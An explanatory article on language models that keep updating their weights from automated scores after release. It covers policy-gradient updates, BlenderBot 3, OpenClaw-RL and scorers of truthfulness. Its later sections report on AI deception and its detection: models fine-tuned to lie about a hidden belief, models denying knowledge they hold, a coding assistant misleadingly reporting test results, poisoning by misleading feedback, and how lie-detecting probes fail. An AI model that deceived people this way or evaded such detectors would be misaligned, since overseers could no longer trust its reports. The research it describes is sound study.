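# Language models that keep updating their weights in use from automated scores of their answers

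## What it means for a deployed model to update itself

A self-updating language model is a conversational AI model that keeps changing after its release because software scores its answers and a training process uses those scores to adjust its weights. The weights, also called parameters, are the stored numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model responds to text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that a model consists of these numbers and the code that uses them, and that training adjusts the numbers slightly to reflect patterns in data.

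A deployed language model's weights normally stay fixed. A chatbot's servers read them to compute each reply but don't change them, so every user of a given version gets replies computed from the same weights. A self-updating model's weights change while it is in use. The word "self" is loose, since a separate training program makes the changes under rules the developer wrote.

### One question through the loop

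Suppose a user asks a chatbot which planet has the most known moons, and it answers Jupiter. The correct answer is Saturn, but Jupiter had the most for years, and that answer still appears in plenty of older text.

The service saves the question and the answer, which are then graded by a program called a scorer. Here the scorer is a fact-checking system that checks the answer against an astronomy database and returns 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. The training program uses that score, usually along with thousands of others, to calculate which small changes to the weights would make badly scored answers less likely and well scored ones more likely. Making those changes is one update. The developer saves the result as a checkpoint, a version of the weights that it can test, release or restore later. If the checkpoint goes live, the next person who asks about moons is more likely to get the answer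 "Saturn".

An update based on one user's question can change the answer given to another user, who has never met the first and may have asked in different words. The model uses the same weights for every answer, so a correction about moons can also change its replies on subjects that were never scored.

A preprint from November 2026 describes something closer to a model literally updating itself. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), researchers at the University of Illinois and five other US universities gave a model with 27 billion weights the ability to access them, along with graded answers on practice maths problems. The model edited some of its weights directly, with no training step. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But each session started from the original weights, so the gains never accumulated,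 and the graded answers came from a problem set, not from users.

### Changes that leave the weights alone

Most of what looks like learning in today's assistants happens without changing the weights. The simplest case is context, the text the model reads while it writes a reply. A user who replies "No, it's Saturn" will probably get the right answer for the rest of that conversation, but the correction disappears when the conversation ends. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 explainer from the AI news site Transformer, notes that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could already hold about 2 million tokens (word fragments) in its context, or roughly 25 novels.

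Stored memory lasts beyond a single chat. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, seems to remember its users because the service keeps notes from past chats in a separate database and consults them when needed, as Transformer explains. A retrieval system similarly searches a collection of documents or the web and places what it finds in the context. OpenAI separates memory from training in ChatGPT's settings, with memory under "Personalization" and permission to train on conversations under "Data controls".

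A system that updates a record of each user's preferences is harder to classify. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes one that keeps two lists of 256 numbers for each user, one for lasting preferences and one for the current session. After each turn, a simple program scores the user's next message, lowering the score for words such as "incorrect" or "redo" and raising it for "thanks". The system uses the score to adjust both lists, which affect which stored notes about the user it shows the model. In tests with simulated users, this approach matched a strong competing method on task completion and needed less effort from the user. The automatic score changes the system's behaviour from turn to turn without changing the chat model's weights, so a product could work entirely this way and truthfully advertise that it learns from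 every message.

### Training from a score

In the first and longest phase of its training, a language model learns to predict the next word of existing text, so the right answer is already in the text. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own response and receives only a numerical score for its quality. Developers already use this method before release, most famously in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the scores are based on people's judgments of sample answers. A self-updating model continues this training after release.

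Researchers call training data on-policy when the current version of the model produced it. In the moon example, answers from the current weights are the most useful for training, because a score on an earlier version's answer may correct a mistake that the model no longer makes. Each update therefore makes stored conversations slightly less useful.

Training on a score alone tends to push a model towards whatever scores well, including odd or repetitive text that no reader would want. A common restraint is to keep the updated model close to a reference model, which is a frozen earlier version. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty is based on the divergence between the two, which is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all possible answers, where p is the updated model's probability for an answer and q is the reference model's. If the reference model answers "Saturn" 30% of the time and "Jupiter" 70%,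 an update that brings each to 50% has a divergence of about 0.09, while one that takes "Saturn" to 90% has a divergence of about 0.79. The training program multiplies the divergence by a constant and subtracts the result from the score, so a large change is favoured only if it raises the score by more than the penalty. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the change is an improvement, so moving "Saturn" from 30% to 90% is penalized equally if the scorer has the two planets the wrong way round.

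Developers can also limit which weights may change. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small set of added weights that training adjusts while the main weights stay frozen. Transformer compares it to a sticky note in a cookbook and says one adapter needs about as much memory as a short phone video. The comparison also implies that adapters can amend what a model has learned but can't practically replace it with knowledge of an unrelated subject.

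### Truthful and honest answers

An answer is truthful if it matches the facts and honest if it matches what the model represents as true. The two usually go together, but the exceptions are important to anyone designing a scorer.

The answer "Jupiter" was an honest mistake. The model's training text pointed to Jupiter, the model represented Jupiter as the answer, and it gave that answer. A deceptive answer is one meant to create a false belief. Suppose a coding assistant has run two of a program's forty tests, and both passed. When the user asks whether the program works, the assistant replies, "Every test I ran passed." This reply is literally true, but it is deceptive if the assistant worded it to make the user believe all forty had passed.

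Different scorers would grade these answers differently. A fact-checker would mark "Jupiter" down and may well pass the sentence about the tests. A lie detector is a scorer trained to flag deceptive responses, often using a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's internal activity while it produces an answer. A perfect lie detector would pass "Jupiter", because that answer involved no deception, and flag the sentence about the tests. A scorer based on users' reactions might pass both if the first user also remembered Jupiter and the second had not yet run the other thirty-eight tests.

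### Three design choices

A developer first has to decide how often the model updates. It is mathematically possible to run a training step after every response, and research systems such as OpenClaw-RL train on live conversations as they come in. Developers can also collect scored responses and update in batches, every few hours, every night or every few months. Short cycles keep the data close to on-policy and correct mistakes sooner, but they leave less time for checking. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote at a research conference on lifelong learning, points out that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single, static base model.

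Frequent updates also risk catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model learned before. *Transformer* describes frozen weights as a good thing for now, partly because even well-meaning users could make a model lose its original training over enough updates.

The developer must also decide whether an update changes one user's adapter or the weights that all users share. An update to the shared weights spreads what the model has learned, including any mistakes, to everyone, while an adapter update affects only one user. The choice also depends on how much computing each option needs. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), estimates that a model such as DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when one set of weights is generating more than 2,400 pieces of text at once. Running a private copy of the full weights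 for one person might take a hundred times as much computing. These rough figures suggest why full private copies would suit large organisations, while individuals would get adapters or the shared model.

According to Inc. Russia, the start-up Trajectory already lets companies connect an open-source model to their work applications and retrain it automatically on feedback from use. Its customers include Harvey and Rogo, which train models on contract analysis and company valuation. These are specialised models for particular firms, so they provide little evidence about what happens inside a general assistant used by the general public.

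The remaining choice is what supplies the score, which could be a judge model (a second language model that grades answers), a fact-checking system, a probe or a system that reads user reactions. This choice affects what the model becomes more than any other, because training raises whatever the scorer measures, whether or not the developer intended it.

### BlenderBot 3, an early attempt

Meta released a chatbot in August 2022 with the stated aim of having it learn from its users. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the model, which had 175 billion parameters and could search the internet and keep notes about a conversation. Adults in the United States could talk to it on a public website. Each of its messages had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and clicking thumbs-down opened a short list of reasons, such as "off topic" or "nonsensical".

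The word "continually" in the title of the BlenderBot 3 paper has an asterisk. According to the footnote, training would take place in successive large batches and "the model is not updated online". Retraining was also slow. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) presented the retrained version, BlenderBot 3x, in June 2023, ten months after the launch. Its experiments used conversations from the first three and a half months.

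In those conversations, about 30% of participants were adversarial or sent toxic messages, by the team's admittedly rough classification. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were informative but unreliable. When paid raters judged a sample of the chatbot's messages again, they rated 89.7% of the liked ones as good, against 82.5% of those with no feedback. They also gave a good rating to 53.2% of the messages that users had marked "nonsensical", so a system trained directly on that label would have penalized acceptable answers about half the time.

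Xu and colleagues combined the button feedback with the paid raters' judgments to build a reward model, which predicts whether a message is good, instead of training on the buttons directly. They then trained the chatbot to make good messages more likely and bad ones less likely. Raters judged 94.4% of the new version's responses good, up from 85.3%. This is solid evidence that a large batch of deployment data, with paid people correcting the scores, can improve a chatbot once. It does not show what the same method would do without those people, or over a hundred rounds.

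An earlier experiment by the same group, with paid participants, complicates the case for on-policy data. Shuster and colleagues report that feedback on conversations with 3-billion-parameter models still helped improve the 175-billion-parameter model. Data from older or different models evidently keeps some of its value.

### Does learning on the job require new weights?

BlenderBot's premise that a model should learn from its users became a subject of public dispute in 2025. Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take years to solve, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the problem might be easier to solve than it looked. Transformer reports that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

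Others doubt that the weights need to change. Patel himself puts their case well in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026). People often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful. If a context window could hold those six months, the model could learn the job by reading its own record, without changing its weights. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz offered a more modest version of the argument in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. Patel had complained that a model helping him with an essay picked up his style after a few paragraphs and lost it when the session ended. Mowshowitz suggested saving some good examples and supplying them at the start of the next session.

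Patel replies that models tend to get worse as the context grows very long. Amodei told him that this may happen when developers train models on shorter contexts than they serve. A model's working memory for its context also grows with everything it takes in, whereas learning in the weights compresses experience, which Patel thinks helps the model generalise. He estimates that 30 to 50% of a laboratory's computing goes to serving users, and he considers it wasteful that none of this work improves the model, since deployment is where its real mistakes come to light. In his August essay, he compares today's assistants to a line of saxophone students who each play once and leave written notes for the next. He argues that no set of notes would let a beginner play well on the first try.

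The saxophone argument is the weakest of these, because playing one is a physical skill and a language model's work is mostly text. Training on longer contexts may also fix the trouble with long ones. The argument from deployment is stronger. Mowshowitz's saved examples can convey one writer's style, but that writer's context doesn't include the mistakes the model made with a thousand other people. A company could try to summarize those lessons in shared notes, but nobody in this exchange offers an experiment comparing such notes with a weight update. Context may therefore be enough for personal preferences, and the case for changing weights seems to rest mainly on pooling experience across users.

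Some researchers are trying to combine stability with learning during use. Google's Titans design attaches a small memory module to a frozen core model, and the module changes its own weights in response to surprising input. A later Google method, Nested Learning, lets different parts of a network change at different speeds. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, says in the company's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that the results do not solve the problem of forgetting. He also says that fixed weights give customers consistency: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today."

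### What the major assistants are known to do

As of December 2026, no major assistant is publicly known to update its shared weights after each response. Transformer states that deployed frontier models have frozen weights, and that telling a model it did well in a chat has no effect on them. In August 2026, Patel still described a base model that updates every day as a future development. Among live products, the coding tool Cursor has documented an update cycle of about five hours, which is fast but still done in batches.

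A conversation with a model whose weights are frozen can still affect a later version. The March 2026 version of OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that ChatGPT improves by further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. Business customers' conversations are used only if they opt in. Praise typed into ChatGPT doesn't change the current model's weights, but it may end up in the training data for a future version.

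OpenAI gives no timetable for that training, and its wording is consistent with training every night or every six months. Outsiders can't easily find out, because the weights are secret and chatbots' built-in randomness means they can answer the same question differently even when the weights haven't changed. A company could also test rapid updates on a small share of its users without announcing it. The lack of public evidence is therefore a reason to doubt that any major assistant updates after every response, but it doesn't rule out the possibility.

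## How one scored response changes the weights

When the fact-checker in the moon example gives "Jupiter" a bad score, the training program has to turn that one number into a small change to each of billions of weights. The standard method is the policy gradient, a rule from reinforcement learning. The "policy" is the set of probabilities the model assigns to its possible responses.

### The update rule

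Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, start from REINFORCE, the basic algorithm for learning from scores. For a single response, its update is:

Δθ = η(r − b)∇log π(y|x)

- θ stands for the model's weights, and Δθ for the change to them.
- x is the prompt, including the conversation so far, and y is the model's response.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model, with its current weights, gives response y to prompt x.
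- ∇log π(y|x) is the gradient of the logarithm of that probability. It is a list with one number per weight, measuring how quickly the logarithm rises as that weight increases.
- r is the score.
- b is the baseline, usually an estimate of the average score the model gets on this prompt.
- η is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step.

The update makes a response more likely if its score is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. When scores range from 0 to 1, a score of 0 makes the response less likely only if the baseline is positive, because a score of 0 with a baseline of 0 changes nothing.

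The formula does not include the correct answer. The score sets only the direction and size of the step, and the gradient depends on the response the model gave. Penalizing "Jupiter" therefore shifts some probability to the model's other answers, which may include "Uranus" as well as "Saturn".

### A model with two possible answers

Suppose the model can give only two answers, the truthful "Saturn" with probability p = 0.6 and the false "Jupiter" with probability 0.4. The scorer always gives +1 to "Saturn" and −1 to "Jupiter", and the baseline is 0.

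For simplicity, we can treat the model as having a single weight, z = log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of the truthful answer. When p = 0.6, z is about 0.41. The gradient of log p with respect to z is 1 − p, and the gradient of log(1 − p) is −p. Substituting these gradients into the formula gives the change in z for each answer.

| Answer given | Probability | Score | Gradient | Change in z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
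| Saturn | 0.6 | +1 | 0.4 | +0.4η |
| Jupiter | 0.4 | −1 | −0.6 | +0.6η |

Rewarding the truthful answer and penalizing the false one both raise z. The expected change is 0.6 × 0.4η + 0.4 × 0.6η = 0.48η, or 2ηp(1 − p) in general. With η = 0.1, an average update raises the probability of "Saturn" from 60% to about 61.1%. In a real model, many weights jointly determine z, so the expected change has an additional factor but still includes p(1 − p).

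The p(1 − p) term is largest when the model is equally likely to give either answer and shrinks towards zero as one answer becomes nearly certain. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) uses the same quantity, the variance of a right-or-wrong score, to decide which training prompts should get more attempts. The model has little left to learn from prompts it already answers correctly almost every time.

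A mistake the model makes almost every time is also slow to correct through scores alone, even if the scorer always catches it. If the model answers "Jupiter" 99% of the time, each score of −1 moves z by only 0.01η. A "Saturn" answer would move it by 0.99η, but the model gives that answer only once in a hundred attempts.

### Why one response is weak evidence

The scores of +1 and −1 made the example unusually simple, because either answer moved z up. Suppose instead that the scorer gives 0.9 to "Saturn" and 0.7 to "Jupiter", which still ranks them correctly. With a baseline of 0, the update reinforces any answer with a positive score, so "Saturn" moves z up by 0.36η but "Jupiter" moves it down by 0.42η. The expected change is still upwards, at 0.048η, but 40% of single responses push the model towards the false answer.

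This spread between one update and the next is the variance of the gradient estimate, which Xu and Ding call a significant drawback of REINFORCE. A good baseline removes much of it. If b is the average score, 0.82 here, "Saturn" moves z up by 0.032η and "Jupiter" by 0.072η. The expected change is still 0.048η, but now every response moves z in the right direction.

In a longer answer, a single score also changes the probability of tokens that were correct. The logarithm of a response's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, so the score multiplies the gradient of every token. If the chatbot writes four correct sentences about the gas giants and then names Jupiter, a score of −1 makes the correct sentences less likely along with the wrong name. Over many responses this tends to even out, since similar sentences also appear in answers that end with "Saturn" and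 score +1, but an update from one response doesn't include those other answers.

Developers who train a model before release can get a baseline by having it answer each prompt several times. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method, the training program might draw a group of eight answers to one prompt and use their average score as b. The model learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same score, because every r − b is then zero. In the two-answer example, that happens in fewer than 2% of groups when p = 0.6 and in about two-thirds when p = 0.95.

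A live conversation supplies only one answer per prompt. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, rule out GRPO for deployed agents because nobody can rewind a real situation and try again. A server could generate seven more answers to a plain factual question in the background and send them to a fact-checker. That doesn't work when the score comes from the user's reaction, since the user never saw the other seven, or when the response was an action such as sending an email.

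*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) proves that, for a fixed number of responses and a given baseline, taking one response from each of many prompts gives the lowest variance. The difficulty with one response per prompt is finding the baseline. For its comparison, the paper calculated each prompt's baseline from eight extra responses generated beforehand, which a live service wouldn't have.

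Xu and Ding solve this by keeping a running estimate of the model's success rate on each prompt and using it as b. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 3.4 percentage points higher than one trained with GRPO, averaged over five sets of hard maths problems. But the running estimate works because the training program returns to the same problems. Chat users seldom repeat one another word for word, so a live version would need a way to group similar questions.

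### Batches, delay and reuse

The simplest way to reduce variance is to average the updates from many responses before changing the weights. The noise in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of responses, so a batch four times as large has half the noise. With the generous grader and no baseline, a single response pushes the weights the wrong way 40% of the time, compared with about 28% for a batch of 16 answers to the same question and about 2% for a batch of 256.

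Waiting to fill a batch of scored responses delays each update to the weights. If someone sends an assistant 20 messages a day, a batch of 16 takes most of a day to fill and a batch of 256 takes nearly two weeks. Until the batch is full, the model keeps making the same mistake. Delay matters most for personal adapters, because a service that scores 100 responses a second fills a batch of 256 in under three seconds, although the coding tool Cursor needs much larger batches than these.

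A training program can also use each response more than once. Fallah and colleagues store scored responses in a buffer, and a separate process repeatedly draws small batches from it, updates a LoRA adapter and loads the new adapter into the running server. Because the model may have changed since it produced a stored response, the system multiplies that response's effect by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that produced it, and limits the ratio's influence.

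With one of the three algorithms tested, performance improved as responses were allowed to stay in the buffer longer, up to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50. Reusing responses therefore gets more from scarce data, but only while the model still resembles the version that wrote them.

One test put an 8-billion-parameter model through 100 conversations in which another model tried to make it break the rules in its instructions, changing tactics as the first model improved. The first model followed the rules 27.2% of the time without adaptation, 24.1% with examples from earlier conversations in its context, and between 43.9% and 75.2% with weight updates, depending on the algorithm.

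The dispute over whether a model needs new weights to learn on the job has lacked experiments like this one. On this task, new weights worked better than notes. However, the notes were examples from past conversations, and carefully edited lessons might have done better.

### OpenClaw-RL, step by step

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) gives the most detailed public design for learning from live conversations. The design trains the model behind OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on a user's own computer. Separate processes serve the model, judge its replies and train it, so users never wait for judging or training.

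The assistant sends each request to a server that runs the model. The server keeps replies and tool results as training data and excludes background work, such as organizing the assistant's memory.

A judge model then scores each reply based on the user's reaction, so it has to wait for the user's next message. The system can query the judge several times about the same reply and take the majority vote. The judge's instructions are to give +1 if the user says thanks or moves on to the next step, 0 if the next message is unrelated, and −1 if the user asks for any of the work to be redone or changed. An accurate answer therefore gets −1 if the user asks for a shorter version. The score measures whether the user seemed satisfied, which may have little to do with whether the answer was true.

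The judge also decides whether the reaction contains a useful correction. If the user writes "No, Saturn has overtaken Jupiter", the judge might produce the hint "Use the latest moon counts, which put Saturn first." The system adds this hint to the original prompt and runs the same model over its old reply. At each position, it compares the probabilities of the model's four most likely tokens with and without the hint. Where the reply named Jupiter, the hint makes "Jupiter" less likely and "Saturn" more likely, and training adjusts the weights to shift the model's probabilities in the same direction.

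Hints help with both weaknesses of a single score, since they show which words were wrong and can supply the right ones. They are less common than scores, because a reply such as "Thanks, looks good" contains nothing to correct. A poor hint can move the model far from its usual behaviour, so the system generates up to three and keeps the one that agrees best with the tokens the model already considered likely. It also limits the hint's effect on any one token.

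Training then minimizes a combined loss, L = w₁L(score) + w₂L(hint), with both multipliers set to 1. Wang and colleagues call the score part GRPO, but each live prompt has only one response, so they use the raw score without subtracting a group average. In the update rule, b = 0 and r is +1 or −1, as in the two-answer example. Training leaves out any response that scores 0 and yields no hint.

The trainer starts training after collecting 16 usable replies. The server keeps answering with the old weights during training and switches to the new ones at a set boundary between updates. The experiments used eight graphics processors, with four for training, two for serving and two for the judge and hints.

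### What the OpenClaw-RL experiments measured

Language models simulated all the users in these tests. One acted as a student who wanted homework help without bold text, numbered lists or boxed answers. Another acted as a teaching assistant who wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a third as a teacher who wanted warm phrases such as "well done!" The tasks came from a set of school maths problems. The assistant's model had 4 billion parameters.

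Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions passed before the assistant's first reply met the user's preference three times in a row. They compared their method with Mem0 and Cognee, two systems that store information for later use without changing the weights. The averages over five trials were:

| Method | Sessions when three users share a model | Sessions when each user has a separate model |
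|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining scores and hints was clearly better than using either alone. Hint quality also mattered. In a test with a 32-billion-parameter model, choosing hints at random raised the average number of sessions from about 12.5 to 16.1 (fewer is better), slightly worse than the 15.8 from scores alone.

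When each user had a separate model, changing the weights was no faster than keeping notes in stored memory. It was faster only when the three users shared a model, perhaps because, as Wang and colleagues suggest, the three preferences are related. This supports the case for using weight updates to pool experience across people.

The simulated users made the task easier than real users would. They were told to ask for a rewrite whenever a reply missed their preference, and their preferences never changed. Real users may give up without giving feedback, and some are adversarial, as Meta found with BlenderBot 3. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading corrections could poison the model.

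The session count also measures only style. In one published example, the original grading comment was "Correct answer: 189 hours." After training, the model produced five short passages of praise, each ending in an emoji. The experiments show that the loop works and can quickly teach simple habits of style, but they provide no evidence about whether it makes a model more truthful.

### Training directly on the user's reply

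Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) remove the judge in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. Their method adds the user's next message to the original prompt as information about the future, then recalculates the probability of each token in the model's old response. The logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one replaces r − b, so each token gets its own score.

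In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet," and the user complains that they asked for only yes or no. The words after "YES" are less probable when the complaint is in the prompt, so training makes the model less likely to produce them. If the user's next message is unrelated, such as an arithmetic question after a request for an email, the probabilities and the weights barely change.

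One test of this method used WildChat, a public collection of real users' chats with older OpenAI models. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on users' reactions in 14,000 conversations, selected because they contained feedback, raised its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 49.3% to 51.9%. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common human misconceptions, barely changed, going from 36.6% to 36.5%.

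Those conversations were saved logs, so the new model never interacted with the people it learned from. The live-learning tests used simulated users. One wanted short, casual answers for beginners. After 50 interactions, or about three updates at a batch size of 16, a judge preferred the trained model to the original over 85% of the time. The same 8-billion-parameter model played both the user and the judge, and it was instructed to ignore factual accuracy when judging. A few updates can evidently change a model's style a great deal, which is encouraging for personalization but calls for caution if the feedback is bad.

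### Learning from lessons without a score

In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (March 2026), Dong, Ye and colleagues at Microsoft have the model read records of its own attempts at a task and write down general lessons, adding to the list with each record. A second stage trains those lessons into the weights. The method uses neither a numerical score nor a judge.

In the second stage, the training program keeps a frozen copy of the model and includes the lessons in the copy's prompt. The working model answers without the lessons, and training reduces the KL divergence between the two models' predictions at every token. This pulls the working model towards what it would do with the lessons in its prompt. The KL penalty uses the same measure, but to keep a model near its old behaviour.

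The tests used two small text games with the rules removed. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a three-by-three grid without falling into a hole. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target. The games gave feedback in words, such as whether a move hit a wall or reached the goal.

In Sokoban, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 7.5% of new maps before any learning. It solved 18.2% with general lessons written from experience in its context, and 21.4% after training on those lessons, without them in its context. Training on the raw records instead left it at 7.8%, so most of the benefit came from turning experience into lessons first.

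The lessons worked best for the model that wrote them. A 1.7-billion-parameter model went from 7.3% to 31.1% on Frozen Lake after training on its own lessons, but only to 22.7% after training on lessons from a larger model. Data from another model also helped in the BlenderBot experiments, but here the model's own data helped more.

This method trains the model in rounds rather than after every response. Each round used 20 or 100 training steps with 64 game records per step, or 1,280 or 6,400 records in all. The lessons exist as text before they reach the weights, so a developer could read them and remove a bad one, which is much easier than checking the gradient from a thumbs-down. However, while a game reliably records whether the player fell into a hole, a chatbot's users may be wrong about whether an answer was true.

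### What "after each response" can mean

A company that says its model learns after each response could mean only that software scores each one. OpenClaw-RL scores a response when the user sends another message, but the last reply in a conversation has no reaction to score.

The company might instead mean that it computes a gradient from each response. This makes no difference to users if the weights stay fixed while the gradients accumulate, because averaging sixteen gradients computed one at a time then gives the same update as processing the sixteen responses together. A service could compute a gradient within seconds of every reply and still update the model only once a night.

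In the strictest sense of updating in use, the model would already be using the new weights when it gives its next response. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe an algorithm that updates the weights after each user message, but they used batches of 16 or 32 in their experiments.

If the score depends on the user's reaction, the evidence about one reply arrives in the message that asks for the next. The user would have to wait while the system scored the old reply, trained on it and loaded the new weights. A fact-checker could start scoring the reply while the user was still reading it. But a service with thousands of simultaneous users would already be generating many other replies when any one score came in. Finishing each update before the next response begins is therefore mainly an option for a model or adapter that serves one person.

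## Where automated scores of truthfulness and deception come from

In a live service, software has to produce the score r used in the update rule without anyone reading the answer. It can have a judge model check the answer against the web, use a probe to read the answering model's activations, compare several answers from that model, or wait for later evidence such as a failed test or a user's correction.

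Researchers test a scorer on answers they have already labeled good or bad by some other means. They call these labels the ground truth. The detection rate and the false alarm rate both depend on the threshold score for flagging an answer. The AUC (area under the curve) is a common summary that doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the scorer ranks a random bad answer as more suspect than a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect scorer gives 1.

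### Checking claims by search

A judge with search, such as SAFE or FActScore, uses a language model to split the text of an answer into small claims, search for evidence on each one, and decide whether the evidence supports it. Suppose a chatbot writes that Saturn has the most known moons and that Galileo discovered Titan. The judge should accept the first claim and reject the second, because Christiaan Huygens discovered Titan. If the score is the share of supported claims, this answer gets 0.5.

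This is slow and expensive. A single sentence can produce tens of claims, each needing several searches and calls to a model, as Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) report in *Features as Rewards* that, for 300 steps of a training run meant to reduce false claims, scoring with Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search would have cost about $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for probes. The smaller figure covers only running the probes, not producing the judge's labels they learned from.

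Obeso and colleagues also measured how accurate such a judge is. They had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name, date, citation or similar detail in a long answer and mark it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. They counted details with either of the last two verdicts as hallucinations (plausible but false statements), even if a detail was true but too obscure to find. A person who did their own web searches agreed with the judge on 84% of 50 details. The researchers also planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The judge caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered details.

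Neither test could reveal mistakes in the sources, because the person searched the same web and the planted-error test relied on Wikipedia being right. A judge with search measures whether an answer agrees with the search results. If the search returns an article from when Jupiter had the most known moons, the judge will mark "Saturn" as false however carefully it reads. An error that many websites have copied is even harder to catch, because the copies look like independent confirmation.

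A web search can't show what a model knows, either. For example, Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies and honest replies from four open models, includes cases in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has answered correctly elsewhere. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that judge models that read the transcript were the strongest detectors on the benchmark overall but couldn't detect these lies.

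### Reading the model's activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe turns one of these lists into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of the same length that sets how much each activation counts, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training on labelled examples sets w and b. Since the model already computes h, the probe adds almost no computation or delay and can score an answer while the model is still writing it.

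Obeso and colleagues trained probes to recognise the details that their judge had labelled as hallucinated. Their best version added a LoRA adapter to the model to make the signal easier to read. For Llama 3.3 70B, the table compares this version with semantic entropy, which samples several answers to a question and measures how much they differ in meaning.

| Test material | Used in training? | Semantic entropy, AUC | Probe, AUC | Probe's detection rate at 10% false alarms |
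|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | Yes | 0.71 | 0.90 | 72% |
| Trivia | Yes | 0.81 | 0.98 | 95% |
| Long medical answers | No | 0.60 | 0.91 | 71% |
| Maths problems | No | 0.79 | 0.88 | 65% |

The probe worked about as well on medicine as on the subjects it was trained on, and it transferred reasonably well to identifying wrong maths solutions. It therefore seems to detect something more general than a list of suspicious names. For the long answers, however, the judge's labels were used as the ground truth, so a probe that had learned the judge's mistakes would have scored well for repeating them.

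Probes trained only on short answers also did worse on long ones, with an AUC about 0.10 lower than that of probes trained on long answers. The method is better suited to detecting invented details than false connections between real ones, such as "Galileo discovered Titan."

Performance can drop again once a probe is in use. Prasad and colleagues trained a probe to predict Gemini's labels, and it reached an AUC of 0.94 on validation data. They then used it to check phrases that another probe had selected in new text from the model they had trained. At a fixed threshold, 85% of its flags were correct, but it caught only 56% of the hallucinations.

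### Honest mistakes and unfamiliar lies

A lie detector is meant to detect something narrower than false statements. Al Zami and colleagues count a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false, and they take the model's belief to be whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pressures it to lie. By this definition, the honest mistake "Jupiter" isn't a lie. A more sensitive probe of belief wouldn't catch the mistake, because the probe measures only what the model believes, not whether that belief is true of the solar system.

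This definition also makes lie detectors hard to test, since the tester has to establish what the model represented as true. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) reports that about 25 researchers agreed almost unanimously that any serious study should explain how it established this. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a simple rule, counting a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right.

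The broadest recent test is *Did you lie?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute. Cooney, Africa and Irving took trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then added instructions that led it either to lie or to be honest. They also fine-tuned models to lie about themselves. One of these models treated every user as a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. For these trained lies, the researchers kept only replies in which the model's written reasoning showed that it held the hidden belief. They also checked that the belief affected other tasks, such as choosing feminine word endings when translating a user's sentence into French.

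The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of honest answers that the detector passes, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo, a probe trained on simple facts paired with honest or deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie, a probe that reads the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
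| A classifier that uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A judge model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. It had an advantage in this test because the researchers had selected replies whose reasoning revealed the lie.

Part of Apollo's collapse came from its threshold. Its AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still tended to rank lies above honest answers. But the researchers had set the threshold to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions, and that setting worked badly on the new lies. Apollo also did poorly when a prompt, with no fine-tuning, told the model to hide the user's gender, which suggests that its training had not prepared it for this kind of lie. Did-You-Lie did well on the prompted version, so fine-tuning probably caused its decline. None of these models had been trained to evade a detector, and such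 training could make their lies even harder to detect.

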